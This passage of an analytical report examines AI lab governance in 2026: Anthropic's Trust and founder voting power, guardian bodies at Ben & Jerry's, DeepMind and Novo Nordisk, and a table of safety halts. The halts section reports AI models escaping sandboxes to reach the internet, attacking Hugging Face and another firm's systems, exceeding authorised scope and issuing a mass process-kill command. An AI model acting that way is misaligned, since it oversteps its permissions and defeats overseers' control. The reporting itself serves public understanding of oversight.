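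Dario Amodei does not control that majority alone. Each of the seven founders has one vote inside Founder LLC, and four votes normally decide how the Class F share is voted, though some decisions need more. If the founders cannot reach a majority, the share's votes generally follow the split among ordinary Class A shareholders. The two Amodeis would therefore need the support of two other founders to elect their preferred director.

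Before the listing, one seat belonged to investors because Anthropic wanted their view represented on the board. The founders can now choose the directors for all three seats outside the Trust's control. This protects the company from investors who want faster growth, but it also removes a director who might have disagreed with both the founders and the trustees.

The Trust may not fully control its fourth seat either. In The Irish Times' *After Anthropic's public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026), Jesse Fried, the Harvard professor who criticised the outcome of OpenAI's 2023 dismissal, argues that a committee controlled by the founders can help to overrule one of the Trust's four appointments, and he regards the Trust's authority as diluted. If this means that the committee must consent, the Trust can choose three directors freely but needs the founders'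 approval for the fourth.

Other accounts, including Stokel-Walker's, credit the Trust with four of the seven seats and mention no such condition. The cover of Anthropic's October filing says the Trust "generally has the authority to elect and remove" the Class T directors, and the word "generally" leaves room for an exception.

The membership of the nominating committee makes Fried's concern more pressing. Nasdaq, where Anthropic's shares trade, normally expects a listed company to have an independent committee for nominating directors. It exempts a "controlled company", and The Standard reports that Anthropic qualifies because the Trust controls the board. The Trust's power to choose most of the directors thus allowed Anthropic to put Daniela Amodei, one of its founders, on the committee that may restrict that power.

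### Voting on the March run

Suppose the company in the earlier example, which planned a three-month run from 1 March, is Anthropic. The question has to reach the board first. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen nothing in the prospectus explicitly requiring management to defer to the board over the release of a powerful but potentially dangerous model. Releases are public and easy to identify. If the prospectus does not specify who decides about them, the directors probably cannot count on management to bring them a training run, and one of them would have to raise it.

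Suppose Narasimhan's committee does so, and the board votes on 10 March on a motion to stop the run. Three of the Trust's four directors vote for it, and the three directors elected by the founders' votes vote against it. If the fourth Trust director votes for it, the motion passes four to three and the officers must cancel the run, but if she sides with management, it fails by the same margin.

If her seat is vacant, the vote is three to three. Under the charter as it stood before the listing, Amodei could break the tie by casting a second vote against the motion, and the run would go ahead. A rule requiring the board to approve every large run would not help the Trust's directors either, because he could use his second vote to approve the run. He would have to stand aside only if he had a conflict of interest. A vote on his own dismissal would surely be one, but a decision about research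 probably would not. Anthropic was expected to amend its charter again just before it listed, so the tie-breaking rule may have changed.

Some invented probabilities show how much depends on the fourth seat. Suppose the three founder-elected directors are certain to vote against stopping the run, and each of the Trust's four directors votes to stop it with probability 0.8, independently of the others. All four are needed, so the motion passes with probability

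0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41.

If the founders had a say over the fourth director and she is only 50% likely to vote to stop, the probability falls to 0.8³ × 0.5, or about 26%.

Suppose the safety staff's evidence persuades one of the three founder-elected directors. The motion then needs only three of the Trust's four directors. It passes if the first three all vote to stop (0.8³ ≈ 0.51), or if exactly two of them do and the doubtful fourth joins them (3 × 0.8² × 0.2 × 0.5 ≈ 0.19), for a total chance of about 70%. In this example, the chance without the founder-elected director's vote is 26%, and replacing the doubtful director with one as cautious as her colleagues would raise it only to 41%. The trustees might therefore do better to help the safety staff present convincing evidence than to prepare for a fight over seats.

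How directors interpret the mission also matters, as it did at OpenAI. In HeadTopics' *Anthropic's massive IPO is a stress test for public benefit corporations*, the law professor Jill Fisch says the meaning of socially responsible AI is "just really contestable". If a director and the trustees interpret Anthropic's mission differently, the trustees' only remedy is to remove her.

### How long a second attempt would take

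If the motion fails on 10 March, the trustees can replace a director who voted with management. They have to find a candidate and, if the fourth seat is the one in dispute and Fried is right, get the founders' committee to accept her. The new director then needs time to study the case before the board votes again. The run finishes at the end of May, so all of this has to happen in less than twelve weeks.

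If the trustees had already chosen a willing candidate, two or three weeks might be enough. But they left Kreps's seat empty for more than four months, and a delay that long would push the second vote into July, when the model would be finished. The vacancy in 2026 was not an emergency, and the trustees might move much faster in one. They would also, however, be asking someone to join the board during a public quarrel and, at her first or second meeting, to vote against the chief executive.

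Removing the fourth director without replacing her would not stop the run, because the board would be tied and, under the old charter, Amodei's extra vote would let the run continue. If the founders could reject every candidate for that seat, they could keep the board tied until the run was over. The trustees' threat to remove her is therefore weaker than it looks, since she knows that carrying it out would not stop this run.

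The trustees are in a better position if the director who sided with management holds one of the three seats they fill freely, because they could appoint a replacement without the founders' agreement and no committee could delay the appointment. They therefore have reason to put their most cautious candidates in those three seats and fill the contested one with someone the founders trust, such as an experienced executive. They would then rely on that director being open to persuasion.

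The trustees can also act without a board vote. They could ask Amodei for an explanation, or resign together and give their reasons. A joint resignation would attract attention from regulators, customers and staff, and might embarrass the company into postponing the training run. But the Trust would lose trustees who were willing to use its power.

### Who can overrule the trustees

In 2023 Anthropic explained that it needed a way to change the Trust, because such structures are rarely right on the first try, but that the process should not be so easy that investors could get rid of the Trust when the stakes were high. Morley and colleagues describe three ways to change it. The trustees could agree on a change with the shareholders. They could also agree on one with the company's directors, but only until the Trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board, presumably because after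 that the trustees would be negotiating with people they had chosen. Finally, a large enough supermajority of shareholders could act without the trustees' consent, and the required majority rose as the Trust gained power.

Anthropic called this last route a "failsafe" and did not publish the percentages. In 2024, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* identified voting thresholds in the charter. It considered them the only moderately important new information there, and said its writer's earlier concerns about the Trust all still stood in some form.

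By September 2026 the charter had changed, and loops found no provision in the amended version for other shareholders to override the Trust. Turning the Class T share into ordinary stock required the Trust's consent as well as large majorities of several classes of shareholders. He concluded that any means of dissolving the Trust without its consent must be in the trust agreement, which was not public. A separate voting agreement was not public either. The Trust appeared to have signed it, and it might restrict the Trust's choice of directors. He thought Anthropic might publish both documents during its listing.

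The terms reported after the listing are different again. According to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), dissolving the Trust requires the approval of all seven co-founders and a majority vote among shareholders with voting rights. Any one founder could therefore stop outside investors from dissolving it.

This is a strong protection if the founders disagree with one another. If each were 90% likely to support dissolution and decided independently, all seven would support it only about 48% of the time (0.9⁷). But their decisions are not independent. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* describes a group that left OpenAI together in 2020 and has stayed united since. If they quarrelled with the trustees over a training run they all wanted, they would probably also agree to dissolve the Trust.

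The second requirement depends on which votes count. If Founder LLC's 50.1% counts towards the majority, the founders can satisfy it alone and the shareholders' vote adds no protection. Roberto Tallarita, an assistant professor at Harvard Law School, told NPR that in a fight over an important safety decision the founders and the employees could "basically ally against the trustee". Mowshowitz reads the filing the same way. The founders would not need allies if they could win the vote alone, so the rules probably either exclude the Class F share or give employees a separate say.

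Employees have a say through Class E stock, which has no economic rights and carries votes only on certain limited matters. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026), relaying a report in The Information before the filing, described it as a source of tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues. Without it, the founders and employees might struggle to reach a majority. NPR puts each founder's stake at more than $20 billion and the employees' combined equity at about $232 billion. At the $1.5 trillion valuation expected in October, the founders together would own at least 9% of the company and the employees about 15%. Their share of the votes would be somewhat larger, because Anthropic's business partners mostly hold non-voting stock.

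Employees would thus have considerable influence in a dispute over the Trust, and their shares give them a financial reason to side with the founders. NPR's figure works out to an average of about $44 million for each of the 5,300 employees, or roughly $17 million if it includes the founders' stakes. A halt to training that cut the share price by a tenth would cost the average employee millions of dollars on paper. Staff could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading, so most of their wealth still depends on the share price.

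Concerns other than money would also influence them. Many people join Anthropic because they worry about dangerous AI, and the employees who tested earlier models might be the ones who had warned the trustees. The founders have also pledged 80% of their equity to charity, according to The Straits Times, so they would personally bear only part of any fall in its value, though a fifth of $20 billion is still $4 billion. An employee vote on the Trust would also look much like the 2023 petition at OpenAI, except that it would have legal force and nobody would have to threaten to resign.

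The time an override takes could matter as much as the number of votes it needs. A listed company normally has to give shareholders notice before a meeting, so the trustees would probably have at least some days or weeks to act. If they could replace a director within that time, the new board could stop the run before the founders dissolved the Trust. The founders might then get a new board and restart the run from a saved copy. The trustees would still have delayed the run and caused a public argument about why the company wanted it so badly.

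### Protection from investors

The case for the Trust is strongest where the threat comes from investors. After OpenAI's crisis in 2023, Anthropic's investors and clients asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same could happen there. He said it could not, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*. He had reason to think so, because OpenAI's directors answered to nobody outside the board, whereas most of Anthropic's directors answer to trustees, who face a yearly vote by their fellow trustees. Anthropic's directors must also consider shareholders' interests, so investors have less reason to fear that the board will suddenly let the company collapse for the sake of the mission.

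Investors were worried that a board might remove a successful chief executive on its own initiative. The features that make this unlikely at Anthropic also make its board less likely to refuse a training run the chief executive wanted. The structure also does not stop staff from leaving for another company, as OpenAI's staff threatened to do.

The listing has strengthened the protection from investors. Shareholders who think Anthropic too cautious cannot elect a majority of the board or abolish the Trust. According to NDTV Profit, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that it may delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its public purpose, even at a near-term cost to shareholders. An investor who bought shares after reading that warning would have a weaker complaint if the board cancelled a profitable training run.

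Mark Levine, who oversees New York City's finances as its comptroller, sees the same insulation as a fault. He told HeadTopics that Anthropic's legal form could in theory help it balance safety and growth, but that the structure leaves full power with the seven founders and gives the public no way to hold the company accountable through shareholder activism. Safety critics instead fear that shareholders could undo the Trust. The rules reported in November address their concern better than Levine's, since they keep shareholders from acting alone against the Trust and give the founders a veto over its survival.

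The Trust has some power, despite the charge that it has none. Its trustees have chosen three of the people who would vote on Amodei's future, as well as the entire safety and risk committee. They can appoint directors who ask difficult questions long before anyone proposes a dangerous run, and a chief executive who has to persuade such directors may plan differently. The trustees could be decisive if the founders split, because it takes four founders to direct the Class F share and all seven to dissolve the Trust. But they can't credibly block a run that all seven founders want. They may not hear of the run in time, they may control only three votes freely, and the founders could abolish the Trust with the employees' help.

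There is no public case of the Trust removing a director or opposing management over a model. Outsiders might not be able to tell whether the trustees advise privately or do very little. The long vacancy in 2026 is the clearest evidence outsiders have of how the trustees use their main power, and it suggests they were not expecting a close vote.

### After the founders

According to Libnanews, the founders' control can end if fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row. The company must then wait 450 days before it takes back the Class F share without payment, so founder control would end about a year and a half after the number of eligible founders fell below three.

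Ordinary shareholders would then elect the three directors the Trust does not choose. The Trust would keep its right to choose the majority as long as the Class T share still existed. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic from then on. According to The Standard, the board would also divide into three groups serving three-year terms, so investors might need several annual elections to replace the directors they elect.

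The trustees would be in a stronger position against a hired chief executive than they are against Dario Amodei. A hired chief executive would not have six co-founders with a majority of the ordinary votes behind him, and might owe his job to directors the Trust had picked. But if the founders dissolve the Trust while they are still in charge, their successors will never face it. Anthropic's filing allows for the loss of the Class T share, and would still require directors to follow the provisions on its public purpose. The directors would then have to interpret that purpose themselves, without trustees who could remove them for getting it wrong.

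## Independence under pressure: Ben & Jerry's, DeepMind and foundation-owned companies

A member of a guardian body is independent if she has no financial stake in the decision, she does not depend on management for her seat or her information, and nobody who dislikes a refusal can remove her for it. Independent information matters because a member who hears only from the executives may never learn that she ought to refuse.

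Few bodies meet all three tests. Most members of OpenAI's safety committee also sit on the company's board, and Anthropic's trustees, who hold no stake in the company, need their fellow trustees' votes every year to stay in office. Outside the AI companies, the closest comparison is Ben & Jerry's, whose independent directors spent more than four years in open conflict with its owner.

### What Ben & Jerry's directors could forbid

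The consumer goods group Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's, a Vermont company known for its progressive politics, in 2000. To close the deal, Unilever agreed to a board it would not control. According to *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026), Unilever filled two of the 11 seats, one of them with the chief executive. The other nine were for independent "Class I" directors, who elected their own successors.

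Unilever owned all of Ben & Jerry's shares, but on paper the merger agreement gave the company's independent directors strong protection against removal. Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Refutation of Allegations Against A Mittal and Foundation* (2026), a court filing, quotes the agreement's rule that Unilever "shall not" remove an independent director unless a majority of the independent directors request it in writing.

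The independent directors of Ben & Jerry's had secure seats but limited authority. They had primary responsibility for the company's social mission, and they could stop the chief executive from licensing the brand in ways that a majority reasonably thought would damage its integrity. Unilever kept control of finance and operations. It also chose the chief executive, to whom all the staff reported, so the directors had no staff of their own to carry out their decisions or tell them what the company was planning.

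For two decades, Ben & Jerry's directors and Unilever settled their disputes in private. According to the directors, the chief executive proposed closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, in 2008, and Unilever dropped the plan after they objected. Outsiders can't tell how much Unilever wanted the closure, and the two delays at OpenAI are hard to interpret for the same reason.

### A refusal that never took effect

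In July 2021 the directors of Ben & Jerry's, chaired by Anuradha Mittal, went against Unilever's clear wishes over sales in territories beyond Israel's 1967 borders. Avi Zinger, a businessman who had held the licence to make and sell the ice cream in Israel since the late 1980s, also sold it in those territories. Ben & Jerry's announced that these sales were inconsistent with its values and that it would not renew his licence at the end of 2022. Against the directors' wishes, the chief executive added a promise to the announcement that the company would stay in Israel under a different arrangement. The directors disowned that promise through the broadcaster NBC.

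In June 2022, six months before the licence was due to expire, Unilever settled Zinger's lawsuit by giving him everything he needed to run the business permanently without a licence, including the Hebrew and Arabic brand names. The ice cream stayed on sale throughout. The directors' power over licences held in the sense that nobody renewed this one, but it did not stop Unilever from transferring the business to him.

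The directors sued, and Unilever settled in December 2022. It agreed to pay $5 million over two years to human rights groups that Mittal would choose, subject to its consent, which it could not unreasonably withhold. Unilever rejected her first choices, and in March 2024 an arbitrator found the rejection reasonable. The directors sued again that November, alleging among other things that Unilever had blocked four attempts to speak about Israel on social media. Unilever denied the claims. In June 2025 it stopped paying the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, a charity that had received about $5 million a year from the company, saying the trustees were resisting an audit.

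These payments show that someone can have a financial stake in a company without owning shares. Such a person may care a great deal about where the company's money goes, and an owner who controls the money can use it as leverage. Mittal was a trustee of the foundation and also ran a nonprofit that it had supported.

### How the owner emptied the board

Unilever spun off its ice-cream brands in December 2025 as The Magnum Ice Cream Company, keeping 19.9%, according to Marrow's *Ben & Jerry's Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company*. Magnum changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws to limit independent directors to nine years, including years already served, which put Mittal and two others over the limit. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026) reports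 that six of the eight directors left, leaving only the two linked to Magnum and Unilever. Magnum reportedly also blocked a new director the old ones had chosen, and it planned to appoint an independent chair who would pick the others.

Ben & Jerry's co-founder Ben Cohen objects that Magnum claimed to be "future-proofing the Board of Directors when they're actually dismantling it" (CFO Brew, *Magnum Ice Cream trims Ben and Jerry's board*, 2026). The former directors call the changes a purge, while Unilever calls them a lawful application of governance rules (BakeryandSnacks, *Ben & Jerry's and Unilever's court battle enters a decisive phase*, 2026). By changing the rules on who was eligible to serve, Magnum avoided the written request that the merger agreement requires for a removal. The two sides dispute whether the agreement allows this.

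The directors have had little success in court. On 21 August 2026 Judge P. Kevin Castel dismissed seven of their claims and part of an eighth. He ruled that the independent directors and the foundation had no right to sue on the company's behalf, according to DairyReporter's *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever* (2026). In September Magnum accused Mittal of abusive and discriminatory conduct and of fostering a toxic culture, as Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026) reports. The plaintiffs had rejected earlier allegations against her in their January filing.

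Much of this could happen to a body that tried to stop a training run. Executives could hand the model, the data and some of the researchers to a partner with its own computers, much as Unilever transferred Ben & Jerry's Israeli business to Zinger. OpenAI's Foundation must approve a sale of the company, but a joint project with a cloud supplier might not count as a sale. Anthropic must notify its trustees before it transfers a sufficiently capable model, but it does not need their consent.

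Ben & Jerry's directors announced their refusal 17 months before it would take effect, and Unilever used that time to get around it. A body that refuses a run well in advance, to spare the company wasted spending, gives management the same opportunity. Magnum cleared the independent directors from the board in less than six weeks, from mid-December to late January. That is about half the length of the March run, so if an owner acted as quickly in early March, members could be gone with most of the training still to come. To be secure, a guardian body needs protection against new eligibility rules as well as dismissal.

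### DeepMind's bid for autonomy

Ben & Jerry's got its independent board as a condition of its sale. DeepMind, a London AI laboratory that Google bought in 2014, sought most of its protection after the sale, although its founders obtained one promise at the start. *DeepMind and Google* (Hodson, 2019) reported an agreement that an ethics board would control any artificial general intelligence DeepMind built. Google did not disclose the board's members.

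DeepMind's leaders then spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure. *Google Unit DeepMind Tried—and Failed—to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (Olson, 2021) reports that one idea was a legal form that nonprofits use, because the founders thought no single corporation should control such powerful technology. Google ended the talks in 2021, and DeepMind's leaders told the staff that spring.

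Money probably explains much of the outcome. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, waived £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debts. The founders were in effect asking Google to keep paying for research it would no longer control. They had already sold the company, so they had little to bargain with except a threat to leave.

DeepMind's founders would have failed most tests of independence, since Google paid them and could dismiss them, but they had excellent information because they ran the laboratory. Members of an outside board would have been secure in their positions but would have known less about the models.

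Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI research group in 2023 to form Google DeepMind. According to its public descriptions up to 2025, a Responsibility and Safety Council reviews the laboratory's work, and a second council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, considers the most extreme risks. Both councils consist of insiders. They sit below Alphabet's board, which is elected by shareholders, and Google's founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold a majority of the shareholder votes. The councils may give a chief executive good reasons to cancel a training run, but no guardian body can overrule him if he disagrees with them, so Google still relies on management's discretion.

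### Companies that foundations control

Foundations have controlled large companies in Denmark for generations. A founder or a family gives the controlling shares to a foundation, which has no owners and whose board chooses its own successors. The foundation votes the shares and spends the dividends on research or charity. The drug maker Novo Nordisk and the brewer Carlsberg work this way. The Novo Nordisk Foundation owns a little over a quarter of the company's capital but holds about three-quarters of the votes, so other investors cannot outvote it.

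The foundation has used this control quickly. On 21 October 2025 Novo Nordisk announced that its chair, Helge Lund, and six other directors would leave after failing to agree with the foundation on who should sit on the board. Shareholders elected the foundation's candidates 24 days later, on 14 November. A guardian body with that much voting power and a list of willing candidates could replace a board in the first month of the March run. By comparison, Anthropic's trustees left one seat empty for more than four months.

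Research on foundation-owned companies is fairly encouraging about their stability. Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2018), in *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners*, found that such companies in Denmark borrowed less, replaced their managers less often and survived longer than others. Earlier work had found them about as profitable as other companies, so Hansmann and Thomsen (2013), in *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership*, compared 113 of them from 2003 to 2008 to see which did best. Results were better where the foundation kept more distance from the company's managers. OpenAI's overlapping boards leave little such distance.

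Founders tend to leave successful companies to foundations, which may partly explain why foundation-owned companies survive longer. The studies also measure only profit and survival, which, as Fried and Reiter stress, don't show whether a foundation would give up a large profit to protect the public. The Novo Nordisk Foundation's purposes are to give the company a stable basis and to support medical research, hospitals and humanitarian work, and most of these need dividends. The trust that controls the chocolate maker Hershey exists to fund a school. Like other investors, both want their companies to make money.

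Novo Nordisk's quick change of board is limited evidence for how such a step would go at an AI company, because the foundation wanted a stronger business and other investors had no reason to resist on principle. A body that replaced directors to cancel a profitable training run would be acting against investors' interests and might face the pressure that OpenAI's board faced in 2023.

### Guardians who do too much

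Critics of guardian bodies usually object that these bodies do too little because they give way to investors, founders and employees who hold shares. Fried and Reiter agree that this can happen but argue that guardians may also do too much.

Fried and Reiter argue that a company can tie a director's pay to profit because profit can be measured. Nobody can measure a contribution to the benefit of humanity well enough to pay for it, so a company cannot give guardians a financial reason to pursue the mission well. If investors cannot replace them either, guardians answer to nobody. They may then cause "double trouble", harming investors and also achieving the opposite of what they wanted.

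Fried and Reiter know of only three companies whose guardians can override investors in pursuit of a mission sharply at odds with profit, and they think the guardians' actions backfired at two of them. Ben & Jerry's directors wanted to stop sales of the ice cream in Israel, but the licensee ended up with a permanent right to sell it there. The other case was OpenAI's dismissal of Altman. The third company is Anthropic, and Fried told Gioino that its structure would have to work for 10 or 15 years before anyone copied it.

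Some of the evidence that the dispute harmed Unilever is weaker than it looks. Fried and Reiter report that Unilever lost almost $10 billion in market value around the time of the announcement in 2021, and Gioino puts the fall at $20–26 billion over the following months. Fried and Reiter's figure is a fall of roughly 6% from about $150 billion, and the press report they cite for it attributes the drop to rising commodity prices. Unilever had also just published disappointing results. Another report they cite links the later departure of Unilever's chief executive to a failed deal with the drug company GSK. The state pension funds that sold their Unilever holdings in protest had owned less than 1% of the company, worth almost $1 billion. The lawsuits and the distraction did harm Unilever, but nobody has separated their effects from those of its other problems.

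How well OpenAI serves as an example depends on why the directors dismissed Altman. If they did so because they did not trust him, as the reviewers concluded, his return was a defeat for them but did not exactly reverse a safety decision. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that the directors may have had reasons other than safety but argue that the result was bad either way. They also count Murati among the safety-minded researchers OpenAI lost, although she was the first to sign the letter demanding Altman's return.

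Scholars also disagree over who caused the failure at Ben & Jerry's. *Social Mission Impossible* (2024), a law review article, argues that the danger is an unchecked parent company that can mistreat a subsidiary with a social purpose. On that view, Unilever broke the bargain, and parent companies should owe duties to such subsidiaries. Fried and Reiter think the directors overreached, because the company's historical mission concerned matters such as sustainable farming and its articles called for a "nonpartisan" mission. Fried has been an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes their paper discusses, though this does not refute his argument.

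Both accounts can be partly right. The directors stretched a vague mission to cover a bitter political conflict, and the owner then used every power the contract had left it. A guardian body at an AI company has an even vaguer mission. Its members could more easily defend a refusal to train a model if they could point to a written danger threshold or a failed test.

Fried and Reiter's remedy is a "kill switch" like the shareholders' failsafe at Anthropic. They expect investors to use it when the guardians are unreasonable, but not when humanity is really in danger. That may work for a model with proven dangers. But a dispute about a training run would be about a forecast, and investors who stood to lose billions could sincerely call a cautious forecast unreasonable. Because of the founders' veto, reported since the listing, the switch now protects the founders more than the investors.

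Fried and Reiter also point to a rule in the charter Anthropic had in early 2026. Certain board decisions could need either 61% of the directors or the consent of the director elected by preferred investors. The Trust's four directors made up 57% of a board of seven, so on those matters they could block a decision but not pass one alone. That would be enough to stop a training run if the board had to approve it first. Otherwise, the Trust's directors would have to pass a motion against the run, and the 61% rule might keep them from doing so alone. Anthropic did not publish the agreement that set out which matters the rule covered, and the listing may have changed the rule.

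Fried and Reiter doubt that OpenAI's present directors will restrain the company too much in the short run. Rivals have caught up, so holding back one company benefits the public less. The directors are also less likely to refuse a risky training run because engineers might leave and the Foundation has a stake in the profits.

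## Who ordered the halts of 2026

AI companies stopped or delayed their own work about ten times in 2026. Several of those halts interrupted training, which a board or trust would find hardest to stop. A developer can evidently pause a training run when its executives want to. The halts are evidence that boards and trusts have power only if a board or trust ordered them, or if executives acted because they expected such an order.

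### Chosen, imposed and anticipated restraint

Management chooses restraint when it would have stopped even without a guardian body. A guardian body imposes restraint when the executives want to continue and it makes them stop. Restraint is anticipated when the executives order the halt themselves because they expect the body to refuse to let them continue, which is mostly how a credible power to block works. In all three cases, the company can publish the same announcement that it has decided to wait for better safeguards.

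The clearest imposed halt of 2026 was the US government's June order that Anthropic cut off foreign users of two models. Outsiders soon knew who had given the order, when Anthropic complied and when the restrictions ended. The only halts publicly credited to a guardian body are two release delays that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee requested. Its chair testified about them in May, so they are separate from the halts that OpenAI announced from July onwards.

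### OpenAI's halts, from July to September

Immediately after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It checked each piece of work before letting it resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, also disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for models the company intended to release. OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs.

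That large run was for future versions of Astra, the model OpenAI released that autumn. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company restarted it on 28 August, after putting new security requirements in place, but kept some smaller experimental runs on hold. OpenAI did not publish the large run's planned start date, so the length of the delay is unknown.

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company's written Preparedness Framework required it to slow development until it had the right safeguards. A White House official said OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily. The company released Astra 27 days later, on 3 September (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). The framework did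 restrain management in this case, although OpenAI had to decide during the delay which safeguards would be enough to end it.

The September pause was wider. The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) that a research model had used a configuration error on 20 September to get limited access to the internet, and that OpenAI had promised to pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. OpenAI then set teams of agents to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the flaws the agents found. Training resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), so the pause lasted at most 11 days.

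During that pause, on 28 September, the press reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* attributes the decision to OpenAI researchers' safety concerns. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. The Safety and Security Committee's power is firmest over this kind of decision. The committee may have refused the release, or the executives may have withdrawn the model before it had to vote.

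OpenAI did not mention the committee in its statements of 18 August and 1 September, but it did describe how its own staff can stop work. When the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams, who should pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A part-time committee could not act that fast. But these employees work for the executives, who can decide to restart the paused activity.

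Staff also seem to have handled an earlier halt, when OpenAI withdrew one model from internal use and later restored limited access. IT Brief New Zealand reported that the model had tried to connect to other running machines and, in another case, had issued a command to kill every process it was allowed to end, but the command timed out.

### Anthropic's halts, from Mythos to the next model

Anthropic's longest known delay was to the release of its Mythos model. In October, Amodei wrote that the company had held the model back from February to June and had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*.

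In August, Anthropic halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and, for several weeks, stopped using its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments. These environments are sets of tasks, often with software tools, on which a model practises. Anthropic announced both steps on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Fortune (2026) compared them with OpenAI's pause and noted that both companies were reportedly preparing to sell shares at valuations of a trillion dollars.

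The halt closest to a cancelled run was Anthropic's delay in pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported on 30 November that Anthropic had put off the start from November until at least January. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) adds that Amodei would extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress on safety and security by January. Anthropic had also postponed the full internal use of one frontier model. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company paused the general release of new frontier models as well.

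At the same time, Amodei announced a standing rule. For 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier", Anthropic will not use it for research meant to make later models more capable, though it may use the model for safety work. Anthropic decides which research counts as safety work. The rule applies to internal use, which a veto over releases would not cover. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei presented these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

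In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls Anthropic's steps "voluntary and unilateral", meaning that no law required them and no rival had promised to match them. That description would still fit if the company's directors had insisted on the steps. Lotz and Scripps News attribute the decision to Amodei or to the company, and neither mentions the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

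The directors at least knew about the pretraining delay. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic disclosed it in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, as a decision to wait "for more than a month". US law requires a majority of a company's directors to sign such a filing. A majority of Anthropic's board was at least four people, and shareholders had elected only three, so at least one of the Trust's directors must have signed. But the signature shows only that the director knew of the decision by late October. Anthropic had by then delayed one model on its own, which qualifies Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus as saying that the company would pace its work only if the whole industry did.

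The Trust's directors probably could not have forced the delay on their own. If the board decided in early October, while the Trust's fourth seat was still empty, they would have needed at least one director elected by shareholders to agree.

### A delay at Meta, which has no guardian body

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, controls a majority of its shareholder votes, and no outside body has a say over its models. Meta's Oversight Board rules on posts and accounts on the company's social networks. Meta nonetheless delayed a model called Muse over safety and security concerns, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Zuckerberg mentioned the delay in September while suggesting that the industry did not need to slow down together.

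Meta had a recent reason for caution, having disclosed on 5 August that a Muse model had broken into another company's systems during a security test. KTVU reports that Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, the startup running the test, that had left the model with internet access.

The table lists the known halts in rough order. The last column records what the public knows about the part a guardian body played.

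| Company and work | What stopped | How long | Who announced it, and the stated ground | Guardian body's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Mythos | Release | February to June | Amodei, months later; a choice that cost part of its lead | Not disclosed |
| OpenAI: models with code or internet tools | Research use and testing | From July until each workload passed a check | OpenAI; the Hugging Face attack | Committee oversees the investigation; no known part in the halt |
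| OpenAI: models meant for release | Reinforcement learning | Two weeks | OpenAI; time to strengthen safeguards | Not disclosed |
| OpenAI: largest planned run | Reinforcement learning | Until 28 August; start unknown | OpenAI; more evidence of alignment | Not disclosed |
| OpenAI: Astra | Parts of development, and release | 7 August to 3 September | OpenAI; its Preparedness Framework | Committee reviews releases; its decision is secret |
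| Anthropic: higher-risk environments | Reinforcement learning and outside cyber tests | Several weeks | Anthropic; security and alignment | Not disclosed |
| Meta: Muse | Release | Not disclosed | Zuckerberg; safety and security | Meta has none |
| OpenAI: most capable models | Training, testing and tool use | 11 days at most, to 1 October | OpenAI; a model reached the internet | Not disclosed |
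| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Astra | Release | No end date given | OpenAI; unauthorised behaviour | Not disclosed |
| Anthropic: next model | Pretraining | At least six weeks, to January | Amodei; security and alignment | A Trust director knew by October |
| Anthropic: newer frontier models | General release, and full internal use of one | No end date given | Amodei; security and safeguards | Not disclosed |

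### Comparing the companies

Meta's delay shows that a company can hold back a model without a guardian body. The two companies that have one went further and interrupted training, while Meta is known only to have delayed a release. Taken alone, this difference would count in favour of guardian bodies.

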